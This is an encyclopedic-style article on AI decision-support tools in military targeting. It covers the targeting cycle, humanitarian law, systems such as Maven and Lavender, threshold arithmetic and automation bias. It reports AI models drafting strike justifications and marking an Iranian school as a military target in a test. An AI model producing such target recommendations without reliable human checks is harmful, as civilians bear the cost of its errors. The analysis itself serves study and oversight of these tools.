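# Human judgement and AI or neural decision tools in military targeting

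## The decision to attack and the law that governs it

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, match a weapon or other means to it, and check the result. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits what they may attack and how much harm they may do to civilians. Both the process and the law developed around people, with analysts studying a possible target, lawyers advising, and a commander making the decision and answering for it.

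Two technologies now bear on that decision. An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets, weapons or courses of action to a person who decides. Such systems are in use. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines their reported use by the Israel Defense Forces since October 2023. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity and translates it into information or commands for a machine. Armed forces fund research on BCIs that could read a soldier's reaction to a possible target, but that work rests on laboratory studies and has no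 comparable record in war.

Decision-support systems and BCIs differ from autonomous weapons, which are usually described as selecting and attacking targets without further human involvement once someone has activated them. The boundary is unclear, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The difference still matters, because a decision-support system leaves a person between the recommendation and the strike, and a BCI takes its data from the person's own brain. How much that person does depends on where in the process the tool is used.

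### The targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out American targeting doctrine in detail. Its targeting cycle has six phases, which may overlap and repeat, and NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016) follows a similar cycle. NDTV reports that the Pentagon revised the American doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026, but the 2018 text is the latest that the public can read.

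Suppose analysts suspect that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds rockets. In phase one, before anyone looks at the warehouse, a commander sets objectives, ranks the kinds of target that matter, and sets criteria for identifying them. In phase two, analysts study the enemy's rocket force as a system, work out which parts the enemy could not easily replace, and open an electronic folder of intelligence, planning and legal information on the warehouse. The warehouse is now a target recommendation, which means that a system or an analyst has proposed it for attack but nobody has yet approved it.

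The warehouse then has to pass validation, in which a board or similar body checks that attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. In a further check, called vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the analysts have described the target correctly. Vetting is optional under the 2018 doctrine, and its result does not restrict the commander's authority to strike. The Joint Chiefs reserve it for targets that carry a high risk of mistaken description or that may serve both civilian and military purposes, reasoning that vetting every target would strain the agencies. Expert attention was therefore already scarce before any AI tool multiplied the number of candidate targets.

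Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. Some places are listed because the law protects them and others because of policy, so an attack on a listed place does not always break the law. Germany recorded this distinction in a formal reservation to NATO's doctrine.

In phase three, specialists work out which weapon would be effective and how many they would need. Trained staff produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian deaths and damage the strike will cause. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that nobody should decide to put civilians at risk "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". The estimate still helps to determine who makes the decision. If the concerns it raises exceed the criteria that the regional command has set, the decision moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

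In phase four, the commander approves, rejects or amends the prioritised list of targets. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on target recommendations and decisions, but the commander decides. Units plan and carry out the strike in phase five. In phase six, analysts assess the damage to the target, the weapon's performance and the harm to civilians, and may recommend a second strike.

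### Planned strikes and targets that appear

All this describes deliberate targeting, in which staff know of a target in advance and schedule an attack on it or hold a plan ready. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours, such as a missile launcher that leaves its shelter or an enemy leader whose location has just been discovered. Forces then follow a shorter sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means confirming what the target is and exactly where it is, and "target" means validating it, choosing a means of attack and obtaining approval.

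The Joint Chiefs apply the same general standards of intelligence to deliberate and dynamic targets, but concede that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when the strike takes place. A single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete the first five steps of the dynamic targeting sequence alone. For the most urgent targets, the doctrine recognizes that a commander attacking weapons of mass destruction in a major campaign may be able to accept more risk to civilians in return for a quicker response. Targeting involved a tension between speed and care well before AI arrived, and a tool that shortens the sequence affects that tension.

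Planned strikes allow more time for checking, but information may go out of date in that time, so a target folder can describe a building as it was years ago.

### What the treaty requires

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers international armed conflicts. *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), the official text from the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that 169 states were bound by the treaty in April 2010. The United States is not among them.

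Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians unless, and only for as long as, they take a direct part in hostilities. To be a military objective under Article 52, an object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The warehouse meets this test while it holds rockets, but may well fail it a week later, once the rockets are gone.

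Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52, an attacker who doubts whether a place of worship, a house, a school or another normally civilian object is being used to support the enemy must presume that it is not. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers these duties.

The proportionality rule in Article 51 prohibits an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian death, injury or damage excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and the drafters gave no ratio between them.

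Most of the argument about targeting tools concerns Article 57, which covers precautions. In all military operations, the parties must take constant care to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from an attack that would be disproportionate. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

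These duties continue after the commander approves the attack. A speaker at a Sanremo roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) describes precautions as a continuous obligation that lasts until the attack, and sometimes through it, and binds anyone with both the authority and the practical ability to act. Some states have declared that certain precautions apply only at or above a particular level of command, but the speaker finds no basis for that limit in the text. On the wider reading, a pilot who sees children in the yard and has the power to abort has a duty of her own.

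Article 36 applies much earlier, when a state develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. This duty plainly covers a missile. Software that only recommends targets does not fire anything, so whether it needs a review depends on how broadly one reads "means or method".

### Which rules bind states outside the treaty

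Customary international law arises from general practice that states accept as legally required, and it binds them whether or not they have joined a treaty. The ICRC holds that rules on the conduct of hostilities exist in custom as well as in treaties, for both international and internal conflicts. Distinction and proportionality are customary rules, and the United States accepts both as binding. On precautions, the humanitarian organisation Diakonia cites Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law, and *Principle of precautions*, from CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, matches Articles 57 and 58 to a series of customary rules. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions but does not treat every phrase of Article 57 as custom.

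The rule that people are presumed civilian in case of doubt is more contested. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied from 2015 that customary law contained any such presumption, and its drafters objected that one would demand more certainty than war allows. On 31 July 2023 the Department of Defense reversed its position and added text on assessing information and on feasible precautions to verify targets. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, finds that the update establishes the presumption but creates confusion about how to apply it. A former combat soldier and military lawyer, writing for the Lieber Institute, criticizes the manual for giving no precise standard for overcoming the presumption. An engineer who sets the score at which a program labels someone a fighter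 must therefore choose a number that no legal text specifies.

Weapons review is the requirement least clearly established as customary law. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy, which also requires autonomous and semi-autonomous ones to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when troops use force. Campaigners want a stronger standard, meaningful human control, which is much disputed. NDTV reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the US policy.

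### Judging the commander

Courts and investigators judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time, not by how the attack turned out. The United Kingdom and several other states attached declarations to this effect when they ratified the Protocol. In the *Galić* case of 2003, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal applied a similar test to proportionality, asking whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

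The standard protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it does not excuse a failure to seek information. In the first hours of the 2026 war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab and killed almost 170 people, most of them children. In an account carried by RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*, anonymous American officials acknowledged that the government had intelligence about the building's conversion from military use to a school, but that this intelligence never reached the strike's planners. If that account is right, the legal difficulty is deciding whether a fact in one agency's database counts as "available" to a planner in another. The answer could change as software makes such databases easier to search.

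The rules rest on two considerations. Military necessity favours the measures an army needs to defeat its enemy, and humanity forbids suffering that this aim does not require. The proportionality rule combines the two. Writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, Queguiner defends the flexible wording of the precaution rules, arguing that mistakes are inevitable and the balance is hard to strike, but maintains that the rules are still clear standards of conduct. The drafters already allowed for necessity, so a commander cannot invoke it as a further excuse after applying the rules. Lawyers disagree about how far considerations of humanity should guide the interpretation of the rules when speed is at stake.

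### Three tasks of judgement

"Judgement" in an attack decision covers three tasks. The first is to establish facts, such as whether a warehouse holds rockets, who sleeps next door and how old the photograph is. The second is to classify those facts under a legal category, such as "military objective" or "civilian taking a direct part in hostilities". The third is to weigh values, which usually means deciding whether the civilian deaths a strike will probably cause are excessive relative to the advantage it will bring. The tasks overlap, because an analyst who looks for signs of military use already has the category in mind.

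A tool augments a task if a person still performs it, with better information, and could reach a different answer from the tool's. It displaces the task if its output determines the answer, even if a person approves it afterwards.

For facts, whether software augments or replaces human judgement depends on whether people have the access and time to check its output. Software that finds a recent image of the warehouse and shows its date and source augments the analyst's work. It replaces that work if it returns only the words "rocket store" to someone who has no means or no time to check them. In classification, a program might lay out the evidence for and against military use and leave the legal conclusion to the commander and the lawyer, but it displaces them if everyone above a certain score automatically becomes a target. In weighing, a casualty forecast with a realistic range of error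 can inform a commander, who then has to decide. A rule that clears every strike forecast to kill fewer than a set number of civilians removes the weighing from individual cases, although the person who chose the number did some weighing in advance. BCIs are harder to classify this way because the device would draw on a response inside the person whose judgement is at issue.

Dorsey and Bo reject the common description of decision-support systems as mere aids. In their view, the systems already take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Anna Greipl similarly argues in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that a program can affect a person's legal status without labelling them a combatant, because its output influences how the human decision-maker sees the case.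 Her example is a system that treats gait or behaviour as a sign of threat and misjudges a disabled civilian whose way of walking was missing from its training data.

Lawyers disagree about whether the law requires a human to perform these tasks. Greipl takes the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" in Article 57 to imply a person. Others argue that the article requires an analysis but does not specify who or what must carry it out. According to NDTV, the April 2026 revision of American doctrine envisages a shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and keeps commanders responsible for complying with the law of war whatever automated tool they use.

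## How AI tools find and rank targets

Most AI targeting tools work in the second and third phases of the targeting cycle, after a commander has set objectives and before anyone approves a list of targets. The label "AI" covers several kinds of program in these phases. One draws boxes around vehicles in drone video, another scores people by their phone records and contacts, a third ranks aircraft by how soon they could reach a target, and a fourth drafts the page a commander reads. These programs infer different things and fail in different ways, so a criticism of one often does not apply to another, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"*.

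### From a sensor to a detection

Staff first decide where drones and satellites look and for how long, and later steps can't find anything that no sensor recorded. In practice, the larger problem has been having more material than analysts can review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drone footage was never watched.

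Object detectors carry out the first search of the images. Developers train a detector on many images in which people have marked and labelled objects. For each new image, the detector returns boxes, each with a class such as "truck" and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Boxes that score above a cut-off appear on the analyst's screen. The label "truck" means that a patch of pixels resembles the training images labelled "truck", but it does not establish whose truck it is or what is inside.

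Developers choose the classes a detector can assign, and that choice can determine how useful its output is for distinction. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, has developed such detectors since 2017. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the programme, describes an early case in which the military wanted to tell men, women and children apart. Microsoft found the finer categories too difficult and reduced them to two, people and vehicles. Practised human screeners could distinguish a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, although an object may occupy as few as three pixels. Manson says the algorithms have improved since then.

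Detectors fail when the scene differs from the training images. Snow, smoke, a new paint scheme or a net over a launcher may be enough. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets his company faces, because the rest are camouflaged. He expects better results in large offensives against equipment in the open. Errors in the training labels are harder to notice. If the people who labelled the images marked water tankers as fuel trucks, the detector will repeat the mistake, and a test that uses the same labels will score it as correct.

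A detection comes from a dated image, but target folders also hold older records, and software will process them just as it does new ones. According to Military Times, sources briefed on preliminary findings about the Minab school strike told CNN that Central Command, the American command for the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that the wall between the school and the neighbouring naval compound was built between 2013 and 2016. If CNN's sources are right, the error was in the data before any software ranked targets.

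### Joining the sources

The next step, fusion, combines detections with radar tracks, intercepted signals, maps and written reports. The software converts each feed to a common format, places it in space and time, and matches records that seem to concern the same thing. In 2024, Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System, the main American targeting platform, drew on 179 data sources, according to Manson's book, as cited by CSIS.

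Fusion can save analysts a lot of work. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of Project Maven, said in March 2026 that his analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. An analyst who can see the warehouse's latest image beside the intercepts and the old folder may notice that they conflict.

This step relies on an inference that several records belong together. A truck seen at ten o'clock, a radio signal at five past and a report from two years ago may all concern the warehouse, or the signal may have come from the house next door. Engineers set the distance and time within which records count as a match, and users may set further rules. Palantir, the data company that supplies the Maven Smart System, says that customers of a related product, MetaConstellation, can define the conditions that trigger an automatic alert.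 A system that does not track where a claim began may also show one informant's claim as three confirmations if three agencies have copied it.

Tools that process speech and text can make errors of their own. The company Primer markets software that picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, translates it and summarises it in bullet points. Wood and colleagues note that a poorly trained system of this kind could treat a harmless local expression as suspicious. The analyst may then see the bullet point on a map without the original words.

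### Scoring buildings and people

Some systems go beyond describing things and estimate whether a place or a person is a target. Israel's Gospel does this for places, and its Lavender system does it for people.

Gospel deals with structures such as buildings, bridges, tunnels and power installations. Wood and colleagues, drawing on press reports, describe it as processing drone footage, intercepted communications, surveillance data and the movements of individuals and groups. For the warehouse, such a system might combine night-time lorry traffic with calls from a known rocket unit. Military use is only inferred from the observed traffic, and a food distributor also sends out lorries at night. Even a correct inference goes out of date once the rockets leave.

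Wood and colleagues describe Lavender as essentially a database that gives each person a risk score. The score reportedly draws on patterns of phone calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of residence. The system then ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. On this description, Lavender adds association scoring to pattern-of-life analysis, which is the study of a person's movements and routines. Association scoring treats a person's contact with suspected fighters as evidence about that person.

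Detailed public accounts of the two systems rest on limited evidence. Most information about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, so the descriptions of its features and rankings are press reports rather than official statements. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve any lethal or destructive action, and has played down the software as something like a glorified Excel sheet.

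To build a score for people, someone has to supply examples of known fighters. If the examples include an armed group's clerks or drivers, the program will learn to find clerks and drivers, whatever their legal status. The meaning of a feature can also change with circumstances. Moving house often may be unusual in peacetime but common among families in a war that displaces whole districts. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024), an essay on an ICRC blog that gives the author's own view, warns that a system might wrongly link a civilian to a commander because the two attended the same school or have an acquaintance in common. Viveros Álvarez also warns that skewed training data could lead a system to treat all civilian men as combatants, and that a single ambulance misused by fighters could make every ambulance look suspect. She presents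 these as risks and does not report how often they occur.

### What a threshold does

A person becomes a recommended target when their score reaches a threshold that someone has set. The threshold's effect depends on how well the program separates fighters from civilians and on the base rate, which is the proportion of fighters in the population.

The following figures are illustrative and describe no real system. An area has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters and 970,000 are civilians. If the program flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians, its list will contain 27,000 fighters and 9,700 civilians. About 26% of the people on the list will be civilians.

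In general, let p be the base rate, s the share of fighters flagged and f the share of civilians flagged. The share of the list who are fighters is then

s × p ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

When fighters make up 3% of adults (p), civilians outnumber them by more than 32 to one, so even a small false-positive rate (f) produces many wrong flags. A single accuracy figure can hide this. The program in the example classifies 98.7% of all adults correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would still be right about 97% of them.

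If the program wrongly flagged only 0.1% of civilians and still found 90% of fighters, the list would contain 970 civilians and would be 97% fighters. Moving the threshold usually cannot achieve this by itself, because a stricter threshold removes fighters from the list along with civilians, and a looser one adds both. The table compares the program's original setting with assumed stricter and looser settings, and with a better program.

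| Illustrative setting | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Fighters missed | Fighters as share of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 90% of fighters, 1% of civilians | 27,000 | 9,700 | 3,000 | 74% |
| Stricter threshold: 60% and 0.1% | 18,000 | 970 | 12,000 | 95% |
| Looser threshold: 95% and 5% | 28,500 | 48,500 | 1,500 | 37% |
| Better program: 90% and 0.1% | 27,000 | 970 | 3,000 | 97% |

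Loosening the setting when commanders ask for more targets adds 40,300 names to the original list. Only 1,500 of these people are fighters, so about 96% of those added are civilians, even though the program and its training data have not changed.

The base rate can also change while the threshold stays the same. If the same program, at its original setting, scores a district with 3,000 fighters among 1,000,000 adults, it will flag 2,700 fighters and 9,970 civilians, and only 21% of the list will be fighters. A test in one city therefore does not establish how reliable the list will be in another. No one knows the true number of fighters during a war, so the base rate is itself an intelligence estimate.

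These calculations describe a list before anyone has checked it. Human reviewers can remove civilians from the list, depending partly on how long they spend on each name. In the example, "fighter" is also treated as a settled category, which leaves out the legal question of who is directly participating in hostilities.

### From a ranked list to a strike package

In the doctrine, the commander's objectives and priorities determine how candidate targets are ranked. Software has to turn those priorities into numbers, for instance by giving a rocket store more weight than a vehicle park, or a fleeting target more weight than a fixed one. Whoever sets the weights influences which targets the commander sees first. A high rank may also reflect a target's urgency or value more than its certainty, so an interface that shows one combined score can make a doubtful but valuable target look certain.

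Next, a recommendation algorithm in the Maven Smart System pairs weapons with targets by proposing and ranking the aircraft or other assets that could carry out a strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS says the platform also shows information about civilian populations in the same interface, but the criteria CSIS lists from the demonstrations do not include expected civilian harm. An algorithm that optimises for time and fuel will rank the nearest aircraft first, even when a slower one carries a smaller bomb.

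Finally, a person or program assembles the package for approval, which covers what the target is, why it matters, where the evidence came from, and which weapon to use. Large language models, which generate text by predicting likely next words, can draft this material in seconds, but they can also write fluent sentences that are false. Suppose an informant said in 2024 that a warehouse might hold rockets, and the draft reads "the warehouse holds rockets." The sentence is plausible, but it omits the doubt and the date. An analyst can check a detector's false alarm by comparing the box it drew with the image, but catching an error in a summary means opening the underlying reports, which the summary was meant to spare the analyst from doing.

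### The Maven Smart System in late 2026

The Maven Smart System (MSS) puts most of these steps on one screen. People often call it "Maven", but CSIS distinguishes it from Project Maven, the wider programme that includes the detection models. MSS is the platform that displays the models' output alongside other data. Manson compares it to Google Earth for war, a map of dots that shows what each one is and whether it is friendly. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the platform publicly in March 2026. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), he describes a user selecting an object on the map with a few clicks, moving it into a workflow, comparing proposed courses of action and then acting on the target. This used to take eight or nine systems. A former senior defence official dismissed the demonstration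 as an "extended Palantir commercial" and said viewers had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war with Iran.

The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Many of them do not select targets. Newer uses include logistics, readiness and budgeting (ExecutiveGov, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Since 1 October, a new licence has opened the platform to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The Army has been preparing a standard eight-hour operator course (U.S. Army, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). NATO (2026) announced that its own version reached full technical operational capability on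 22 June.

MSS is also becoming a programme of record, a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the budget. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the change in a memo of 9 March 2026, with a deadline of the end of September. Harper's report of 22 September describes the order and the deadline but not a completed transfer. The part of Maven that moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had already become a programme of record in 2023, according to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir expands Maven Smart System*. In the memo, Feinberg also moves oversight of MSS from that agency to Stanley's office and promises "rigorous testing and evaluation standards". That wording refers to future testing and gives no results.

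The language model in MSS was, until recently, Anthropic's Claude. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation that describes tools for analysing uploaded documents, building interactive assistants and creating functions that run on a language model. Accounts of Claude's role in targeting go further but are less well sourced. Military Times reports, without naming a source, that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, people familiar with the work told the BBC that Claude and other models helped to identify potential military targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. None of these accounts establishes that a model selected a target without human approval.

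Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in early 2026 over the company's restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In October a defence official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Other sources said that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that, according to Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, the Pentagon now relies on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and on open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. After a change of models, earlier tests of the system's summaries or rankings may no longer apply to what users see, even though the map looks the same.

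Ukraine's Delta is more like MSS than Lavender. It grew out of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer drone unit, and the Ukrainian defence ministry now runs it. Units use Delta to share a digital map of enemy and friendly positions, which they fill in from drones, satellites, sensors and human reports. Developers have added software that detects equipment in drone video, but the shared map is still Delta's main function. Its typical error is a marker that someone put in the wrong place or failed to remove after the enemy left. Lavender scores a civilian population by its phone contacts, which is a different function with a different kind of error, though news reports may call both systems AI targeting.

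### What tests have measured

The best-known accuracy figure for Maven is about 60%. Military Times reports that Maven correctly identifies objects at this rate, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its rate falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. It attributes the numbers to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so the tests are at least two years old and predate much of the system's current use.

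The figures in Military Times indicate that, in those tests, practised analysts recognised objects in imagery better than the software did, and that bad conditions cut the software's performance by roughly half or more. They do not measure whether MSS, which also uses other sources and human reviewers, produces correct target recommendations. Military Times does not give the objects, the sensors, the number of images or the time the analysts had, and it does not define accuracy. A program that misses 40 of 100 tanks and one that labels 40 tractors as tanks could both score 60%, with quite different consequences for civilians.

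Field results have been mixed. Manson was told that after Russia's 2022 invasion, American analysis located Russian mobile missile launchers far better than the Ukrainians could. In one case, the United States gave Ukraine a launcher's location and Ukraine hit the launcher 18 minutes later. This account describes a success but includes no count of failures, so it can't be used to calculate an accuracy rate.

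A tool's confidence scores can also be wrong. An experimental Air Force program was about 25% accurate in real conditions in 2021, although its confidence scores were 90%, according to an earlier interview quoted by Military Times with Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. Simpson attributed the low accuracy to training on the wrong data. Confidence scores are useful for setting a threshold only if identifications scored at 90% are correct about nine times in ten. In this program, a threshold that seemed cautious would have let through mostly errors.

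A newer test, from November 2026, covered general-purpose AI models rather than Maven. The evaluation company Vals gave models publicly available satellite photographs of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separates the school from the military compound. It asked them to mark military targets with coordinates or boxes, and sometimes limited them to three targets. Vals counted an error when a box covered the school or a point fell inside its outline. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest error rate, marking the school in 69% of trials that presented the images as real and in 72% of those that presented them as video-game scenes, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026).

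The 69% rate comes from one difficult site, which Vals chose because a fatal strike had happened there, so it cannot be applied to schools in general. The models also lacked the other intelligence that a military system would have. Still, the images were recent and showed the wall, so outdated data does not explain these errors. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said that current frontier systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

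### Twenty people and two thousand

Claims about productivity are more common than figures on accuracy. The most striking claim comes from an assessment, quoted by CSIS, of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. It found that the corps's targeting cell, which had roughly 20 people and used MSS, matched the performance of the cell that handled time-critical targets in the Iraq war that began in 2003. The older cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history.

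One of these cells worked in an exercise and the other in a war. They are also separated by two decades of improvements in sensors, communications and computing, of which MSS is only a part. The head counts may not cover the same jobs, since people outside the newer cell build the detection models and maintain the data it relies on. The passage that CSIS quotes gives no error rate for either cell. The comparison is good evidence that a small staff can now process time-critical targets at a pace that once required a large one, but it does not show that the small staff checks each target as well as the large one did.

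Officials have made similar claims about the war with Iran. Stanley said that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. According to CSIS, the more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours were ten times what was possible before MSS. Manson cautions that AI was not solely responsible for the first day's total. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, she also reports Central Command's statement that AI has cut some processes from hours or days to as little as seconds. The time needed to search documents might well fall that much, but the statement does not give a time for a whole attack decision.

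The figures from Sankar, whose company sells the system, are harder to use because they have changed. In March 2026 he said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. On those figures, each target would now need less than a thousandth of the earlier labour. In the later interview that Clubic reports, he said that 1,000 strikes in a day had once required 50 people and two weeks of planning, and now required one person and four hours. Both accounts describe a large fall in labour, but the later one gives lower figures for both the old effort and the new.

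## Whether people correct or follow the machine's advice

The Pentagon's standard answer to concerns about AI targeting is that a person always decides whether to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones, according to Lyngaas's CNN report on the Iran war, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

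Hegseth's statement covers who has the authority to approve a strike, but not whether that person would notice a wrong recommendation or how often people reject recommendations. General Michael Kurilla, a former head of Central Command, told an audience that the command had built a system that could handle over a thousand targets every 24 hours, but Lyngaas reports no rejection rate. In March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether people review AI output and at what point, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn's *Questions for Congress* (2026) was still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask about AI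 targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

Even a rejection rate would be hard to interpret, because a reviewer who rejects one recommendation in ten may be catching the tool's mistakes or discarding its correct advice. Researchers can tell which only when they know the right answer, so most of the useful evidence comes from experiments.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants. A reviewer makes an error of commission by acting on the machine's wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a warehouse it has identified as a rocket store when the photographs in the folder show food deliveries. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine raised no alert. If the software does not flag the family living behind the warehouse, the reviewer may never look for them.

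Omission errors can begin before a reviewer sees any case. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a targeting screen that highlights a single building while the aircraft overhead have only minutes of fuel left. The software has already determined which options reach the commander, who can still reject the building but would have to know about the alternatives to ask for them.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. In targeting, it can lead to civilian deaths as well as missed military opportunities. For example, an officer might dismiss a correct warning that a warehouse has become a clinic.

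Improving the software does not automatically solve automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 literature review, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking takes effort, and a reviewer whose last 200 checks all confirmed the machine's answer has little reason to expect the next one to differ.

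A more accurate tool can lead to more missed errors in total if reviewers relax and the armed force uses it more. In an invented example, a poor tool gets 200 of 1,000 recommendations wrong and wary reviewers catch 90% of the errors, so 20 get through. A better tool gets only 10 in 1,000 wrong, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch 30% of the errors, so 7 get through. If the armed force responds by taking 5,000 recommendations from the better tool, 35 errors will get through. That is more than the poor tool produced, although the rate per thousand recommendations is still lower.

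### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied instead on their own judgement, which was wrong.

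The Navy's investigation supports the narrower claim that the crew misread or disregarded correct data, which is not quite the same as overruling a correct recommendation. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people relied too much on the American Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in its equipment for telling friend from foe, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado noted that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and to trust the system, and that the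 system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited briefly.

An instruction to trust the machine more might have saved Flight 655, but it would have made the Patriot batteries more dangerous. The two cases have limited relevance to a planned strike, because both crews believed they were under attack and had minutes at most to respond. Neither system used modern machine learning.

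### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that measure automation bias in a military group. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn had used in their paper. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only survey respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university.

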